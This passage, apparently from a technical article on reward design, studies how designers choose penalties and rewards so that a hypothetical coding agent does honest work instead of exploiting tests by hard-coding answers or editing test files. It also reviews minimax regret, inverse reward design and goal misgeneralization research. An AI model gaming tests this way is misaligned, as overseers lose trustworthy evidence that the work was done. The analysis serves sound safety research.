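| Environment | Perfect attacker, favourable ties | Noisy attacker (τ = 0.01), ordinary plan | Noisy attacker (τ = 0.01), largest margin |
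|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 grid | 0.433 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10×10 grid | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Computer network | 0.655 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

In the computer network, the ordinary plan put a bonus of 1.2 on one decoy and none on the other. The plan with the largest margin used the whole budget, with 2.7 on one decoy and 1.3 on the other. If using the whole budget has no downside for the defender, neither does this extra protection. In the 10×10 grid, the ordinary plan was nearly as robust as the one with the largest margin.

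A margin doesn't replace a model of the noise when the noise is large. At a temperature of 0.1 in the 10×10 grid, the plan with the largest margin earned the defender only about 0.001. A defender who knew the temperature and planned for it could have earned 0.194.

The extra computation was manageable in these small problems. The program searched for the largest margin in 10 to 20 steps, each taking between a fifth of a second and six minutes on a laptop. The smaller grid had the slowest steps, which suggests that size alone doesn't predict how long a problem will take.

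The margin also has to cover the differences that matter to the designer. It does in the network game, because the bonuses are on the decoys and the defender gains whenever the attacker reaches one. Wu and colleagues give a contrasting example in which the designer wants the agent to pass one square but can put a bonus only on another. Two routes lead to the bonus, and only one passes the desired square. Any positive bonus makes both routes best responses, so the designer may get nothing even though the bonus has a margin. A margin that covers changes to the whole reward function, not just the bonuses, would rule out such ties, but the researchers don't have a general test for when such a margin exists.

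### Options the designer hasn't imagined

A margin measures how far the desired policy scores above its best *known* rival, so it doesn't limit what an unlisted option can score. At λ = 4.5, honest work beats both exploit B and doing nothing by 2.5 points. If the agent then finds a way to pass the tests that earns 8 points with one edit, this new exploit scores 3.5 after the penalty, while honest work still scores 2.5.

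Raising λ to increase the margin can even make some unknown exploits more attractive relative to honest work. Honest work involves one edit, so a stronger penalty lowers its score too. A new exploit with f edits beats honest work if its proxy reward is higher than 7 + λ(f − 1):

| Edits in the new exploit | Reward it needs at λ = 2.1 | Reward it needs at λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
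| 2 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 16 |

The stronger penalty protects better against exploits that involve many edits, like the ones the designer already knows, but less well against exploits that involve none. An exploit that earns 3 points without touching the test files would lose to honest work at λ = 2.1 but beat it at λ = 4.5. A bonus for honest work would create a margin without this drawback, but the designer would then need a way to detect honest work.

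Plans based on quantal response also depend on the list of options. Suppose there are ten equally good ways to carry out exploit B instead of one. A perfect optimizer behaves as before, but the noisy agent gives each of the ten some probability, and average true utility at λ = 5 falls from 4.7 to 1.2. The best penalty is now about 6.3, and even with it average true utility is only 3.0. A designer who counted the ten variants as one exploit would choose the wrong penalty even with exactly the right temperature.

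Robust planning has the same limitation, because it considers the worst of the agent's near-best responses only among those someone included in the model of the game. Increasing δ makes it consider more of these responses but doesn't add new ones to the model. To add new ones, the designer has to search for exploits, for example by training a more capable agent against the same penalty in a sandbox. The designer can then add any exploit that agent finds and recompute the margin. Even if it finds none, an agent that searches better may still find one.

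## Designing when the designer is unsure of the true utility

A margin protects the designer against unexpected behaviour from the agent. It doesn't help a designer who can predict the agent's behaviour but isn't sure what it is worth.

Suppose the coding agent's designer works for a client who hasn't said what the software is for. If the client plans to use it for years, the true utilities are the ones used so far. But the client may only need a demonstration tomorrow, with inputs everyone knows in advance. Hard-coded answers would then be good enough, while honest work would miss the deadline.

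| Penalty strength λ | Agent picks | True utility if long-term use | True utility if demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A | −5 | −5 |
| 1 to 2 | B | −8 | 3 |
| 2 to 7 | H | 6 | −1 |
| Above 7 | N | 0 | 0 |

Testing the agent in a sandbox would show that λ = 3 produces honest work, but not whether that work is worth 6 or −1.

### Three rules for choosing a reward

Let C be the set of candidate utilities and π(r) the agent's best response to the reward r. Each of the following rules picks a reward from R:

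- **Expected utility:** *maximize the sum of p(U) × U(π(r)) over all U in C*, where p(U) is the probability that U is the true utility.
- **Maximin:** *maximize the lowest value of U(π(r)) over all U in C*.
- **Minimax regret:** *minimize the largest value of [max U(π(r′)) − U(π(r))] over all U in C*, where r′ ranges over all the rewards in R.

The difference in square brackets is the *regret*, what the designer loses by not knowing the true utility when choosing the reward. Only the first rule requires probabilities.

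| Agent picks | Lowest utility | Regret if long-term use | Regret if demonstration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| B | −8 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| H | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| N | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

A designer who follows maximin sets λ above 7, so the agent does nothing. One who follows minimax regret sets λ between 2 and 7, so the agent works honestly.

Under expected utility, the choice depends on the probability p that the client wants long-term use. Honest work is worth 7p − 1 on average, and exploit B is worth 3 − 11p. The two are equal at p = 2/9, or about 22 percent. Above that, the designer should aim for honest work, and below it for exploit B. Doing nothing is never the best choice, because it is always worth 0 and the better of the other two is worth at least 5/9 of a point, with the minimum at p = 2/9.

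### The case for maximin

By picking λ at random, a designer can do better than doing nothing without assigning probabilities to the two utilities. If λ is 1.5 with probability 7/18 and 3 otherwise, the average true utility is 5/9 whichever utility is the true one. A designer who applies maximin to these averages would therefore randomize instead of choosing N. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the same effect in decision processes with uncertain rewards, where the policy with the best worst case may have to choose between actions at random. Randomizing can also reduce the largest average regret, which falls from 4 to about 3.1 if λ is 1.5 with probability 2/9 and 3 otherwise.

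A defender of maximin can reply that the average matters little after the draw. If the draw gives λ = 1.5 and the client wants long-term use, the designer loses 8 points. Only N guarantees that a designer with a single project loses nothing. The defender can also deny that some set of probabilities must support the choice, because the designer may have no basis for assigning any.

This defence is strongest when doing nothing is harmless and the alternatives could do irreversible damage. It is weaker in this example, where honest work could lose 1 point or gain 6. If the losing outcome were intolerable, the designer should have given it a utility much lower than −1.

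Another weakness of maximin is that it depends on where each utility has its zero. Suppose the designer adds 10 to all four values for the demonstration. This doesn't change which action is better for a demonstration, or by how much. But the lowest value for honest work is now 6 and the lowest for doing nothing is still 0, so maximin leads to honest work.

Regret is a difference between two values of the same utility, so it changes when the utility is rescaled but not when a constant is added. If the designer doubles the values for the demonstration, the largest regret for honest work rises to 8 while the largest for doing nothing stays at 6, and minimax regret now leads to N. Under expected utility, the same doubling raises the probability at which the designer switches to honest work from 22 to 36 percent. Under both rules, the designer has to decide how much is at stake in a demonstration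 compared with long-term use.

### Computing minimax regret

With four actions and two utilities, the designer can fill in a table. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) computes minimax regret for decision processes in which the designer knows only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. Its planner chooses a policy directly, which gives the same answer as the two-level problem if the designer can get the agent to follow any policy.

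They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so it is linear in the rewards, and the largest regret always occurs with every reward at one of its bounds. But with 50 uncertain rewards there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of bounds. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them all by alternating between two steps:

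- Find the policy with the smallest largest regret over a short list of cases. Each case is a possible reward function together with the best policy for it.
- Search all the possible reward functions for the case in which this policy has the most regret. If that regret is higher than any on the list, add the case and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

In the coding example, a designer who doesn't randomize starts with an empty list and might choose N first. The worst case for N is long-term use, where honest work would have earned 6 points more. The designer adds that case to the list and switches to honest work. The worst case for honest work is the demonstration, where exploit B would have earned 4 points more. Honest work is still the best choice with both cases on the list, and no other case gives it a regret above 4, so the procedure stops.

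The second step is slower because it requires solving an optimization program with a whole-number variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier also tried dropping the whole-number requirement, which was much faster and gave an average error well under 10 percent. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard when the designer has a finite list of candidate decision processes, which may differ in their rewards or in how the world responds to actions.

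### Asking the designer

One answer from the client would reduce the regret in the coding example to zero. If the two uses are equally likely, honest work is worth 2.5 on average without that answer. With the answer, the designer can pick the right penalty for either use, which raises the average to 4.5, so it is worth giving up as much as 2 points to get it.

In larger problems the designer must decide which questions to ask. Regan and Boutilier ask whether a given reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint of its current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, but the designer can answer this question with a yes or no by comparing a certain outcome with a gamble.

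Regan and Boutilier choose which reward to ask about by multiplying the width of each reward's interval by how often the current policy, or the rival policy that causes its largest regret, would collect that reward. If the designer considered width alone, the answer might be useless. Suppose the coding agent's designer were also unsure whether exploit A is worth −5 or −25. That 20-point interval would be the widest, but A is worse than doing nothing at both ends of it.

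In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this strategy reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The policies were close to optimal after fewer than 50. When it finished, the intervals still had 68 percent of their original total width. Always asking about the widest interval cut the total width to 16 percent of the original, but regret fell more slowly.

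Regan and Boutilier also tested a problem in which a system divides computing resources between two servers. The problem had 900 combinations of state and action, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12 percent of the combinations. Questions chosen in the same way for a maximin policy covered 68 percent. In both experiments a program answered every question correctly, so the results don't show how well the method works when designers make mistakes.

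Sometimes the answer doesn't arrive until just before the agent starts work. The coding agent's designer could prepare two penalties, 1.5 and 3, and choose between them when the client replies. Lutz and colleagues study this approach for organizations that can train staff in, or get approval for, only a few policies in advance. In all their test problems, the biggest reduction in regret came from adding a second policy, which often brought regret close to zero.

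### Treating the written reward as evidence

The agent can also be unsure of the true utility, even when the designer knows it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that the designer roughly solved the outer problem for the environment in which the agent trained. If M is that environment, the probability that a designer with true utility U writes the reward r is:

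*P(r | U, M) = exp(β × U(π(r))) / Z(U)*

Here U(π(r)) is the average true utility of the behaviour that r produces in M, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(U) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For each candidate U, the agent multiplies P(r | U, M) by its prior probability for U, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

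Suppose the designer of the coding agent knows what the client wants and chooses λ = 3 from the options 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 8. With β = 1, a designer who wants software for long-term use almost always makes this choice, while one who wants a demonstration makes it 1.7 percent of the time. An agent that first thought the two uses equally likely should be 98 percent sure that the software is for long-term use. With β = 0.1, which describes a much less careful designer, it should be only 67 percent sure.

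The agent can also use this inference to identify what it can't learn from the reward. If the designer tested the penalties in a sandbox where exploit B was impossible, any given λ is equally likely under two utilities that differ only about B, so the agent learns nothing about the value of B from the designer's choice of λ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer forgets to penalize it, but lava covers 5 percent of each test map. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design infers that any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training, so it can't rely on the value it was given. It then plans for the worst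 of the utilities that remain plausible and goes around the lava.

In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The robot goes to the square that both sensors identify as the target. The robot handled both versions reliably.

The hardest version had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked nearly as well when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could easily label some lava as the target. The designer was always a program, so the experiment doesn't test whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the formula assumes.

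The robot's caution comes from its planning rule as well as from the inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximizing expected utility means planning with the average of the candidate utilities, which ignores how much they disagree. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one square has an unknown reward, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. A learner that plans with the average values the route across the square at 8.0 and the way around at 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes around. A learner that maximizes expected utility might also go around, but only if it thought unfamiliar squares were bad on average.

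Planning for the worst case made the Lavaland robot sensitive to where each utility has its zero, as with maximin above. The researchers tried several reference points for the zero, and the best was the robot's average experience in training. The robot was also safer when it assumed the worst utility separately at each step, even though no single utility might be that bad everywhere. Regan and Boutilier rule out choosing the utility separately at each step because it gives an imaginary adversary too much power. It probably helped in Lavaland because the robot considered only a limited sample of utilities, and a single one of them might not give every type of terrain a low value.

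### Finding out where the reward fails

Later methods combine this inference with questions to the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) have the designer compare several reward functions, then use the answer to update the probabilities of the candidate utilities. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains that the system chooses a small set of rewards to maximise the expected information from the answer, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in training. Even comparing poor rewards can help, because it shows which failures the designer minds most. Mindermann and colleagues report that their method substantially outperformed inverse reward design in new environments.

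*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that shows the designer new environments instead. In the tests, a simulated car has to merge into the left lane, and its reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. After each revision of the reward, the system proposes the traffic situation where the designer's next revision should reveal the most about the true utility. With simulated designers, this produced better rewards than proposing random situations or the most crowded ones. In one useful situation, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

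He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their institution. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations of seven driving rules when the system chose the situations by this method. In some of the situations the experts rated most highly, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed these situations. But the method is slow because the system has to plan a drive for each combination of candidate utility and traffic situation it considers.

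All these methods need an initial set of probabilities, which designers may find hard to provide. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead start from a single written reward. They also drop the assumption that this reward works well in training, since it leads to very poor behaviour in the problems they study. They train an agent on the reward, compare its behaviour with that of an existing policy, and learn a correction to the reward from people's preferences between the two.

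A preference between two behaviours doesn't show whether the written reward was too low for the better one or too high for the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour the second explanation at first, so their method mostly learns penalties for behaviour whose written reward is too high. The method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the preferences in the experiments came from a formula instead of people.

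### Minimax regret in training

Even with a correct reward, training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1 percent of the mazes, and the mouse can earn at most 1 point in each, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average, so ordinary training may never correct it.

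The alternative is to train the mouse more often on the mazes where its regret is highest. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, these are the mazes with the cheese far from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax regret is within ε of optimal on any mix of the mazes. The proof relies on the mouse seeing which maze it is in, so that one policy can be optimal in all of them. The coding agent's designer lacks this kind of information and can't reduce the largest average regret below 3.1 without asking the client.

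Ordinary training gave the mouse the right goal only if about 10 percent of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. With regret-based training, 1 percent was enough. But in a more complex task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from past scores. The agent had rarely done well in the unusual mazes, which made it hard to tell how much better it could have done.

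Training on the mazes with the lowest *reward* would be the equivalent of maximin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this can fail if some mazes offer little reward to any policy. Training could concentrate on those mazes, where the mouse can learn little about what it should look for.

### Missing utilities and extra options

None of these rules protects a designer whose list of candidates omits the true utility. Suppose the client plans to put the software in a medical device, where the one correction that honest work makes to a test would be dangerous. The true utility of H is then −20. A designer who considered only the other two uses would choose λ = 3 and expect a regret of at most 4. The actual regret would be at least 20, because a penalty above 7 would have given a true utility of 0.

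If the candidate utilities omit the true one, more evidence won't necessarily reveal this. Inverse reward design only shifts probability among the candidates, so an agent can become nearly certain of a wrong utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the Lavaland robot had represented terrain only by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of those values would have closely approximated the true reward.

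Regret also depends on which options the designer considers. Suppose the designer finds a new reward that leads the coding agent to deliver a flashy prototype, worth 9 as a demonstration and −10 in long-term use. The prototype has a regret of 16 if the client wants long-term use, so a designer who follows minimax regret won't choose it. But it raises the best possible result for a demonstration from 3 to 9. The largest regret is now 10 for honest work and 9 for doing nothing, so adding an option the designer won't choose makes them switch from honest work to doing nothing. This can't happen with maximin or expected utility, because neither scores an option by comparing it with the best alternative.

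The designer must also decide whether to measure regret against results that no available reward can produce. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which deals with choosing treatments for people, measures regret against the best policy in a specified class. Suppose the coding agent's designer can't raise λ above 1.5, so that only exploits A and B are possible. If regret is measured only against these two, A's largest regret is 8 and B's is 3, so the designer chooses B. If it is measured against all four actions, A's largest regret is 11 and B's is 14, so the designer chooses A. The first comparison seems more sensible for designing a reward, since the designer can't obtain the other two actions.

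### When caution makes the agent useless

Adding candidates reduces the chance of omitting the true utility but can leave the designer with no acceptable option except doing nothing. If the coding agent's designer adds a far-fetched candidate in which honest work is worth −100 and the other actions keep their long-term values, both maximin and minimax regret lead to N, however unlikely the new candidate is. Under expected utility, giving the new candidate a probability of 1 percent lowers the value of honest work by only about 1 point. Honest work remains the best choice if the designer still considers the other two uses equally likely.

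Cautious agents can also miss opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer will be essential to distinguish the two.

Another remedy is to limit how far the candidates can differ from the written reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every utility that has a given correlation c with the proxy reward, measured on the behaviour of a trusted reference policy. They then train the agent for the worst of these. Relative to the reference policy, the agent's gain in true utility is at least:

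*c × g − √(1 − c²) × √(d − g²)*

Here g is the gain in proxy reward, and d measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the reference policy. The gains are in standard deviations. Suppose c is 0.4 and two policies both raise the proxy by 1. The policy with a d of 1.1 raises true utility by at least 0.11, while the one with a d of 2 could lower it by as much as 0.52. The agent can therefore still improve on the reference policy, but only by staying close to it. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that does things the reference policy never does, because the correlation gives no information about them.

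The researchers tested the method on simulated problems including traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. Its worst-case results were better than those of an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, and its results on the true reward were still competitive. A second version is limited to utilities that are weighted sums of known features, which rules out many implausible utilities and makes the agent less cautious. Its advantage shrank when the researchers judged it by utilities with features missing from its training. In both versions the designer must choose c without seeing the true utility, and the researchers know of no principled way to do so.
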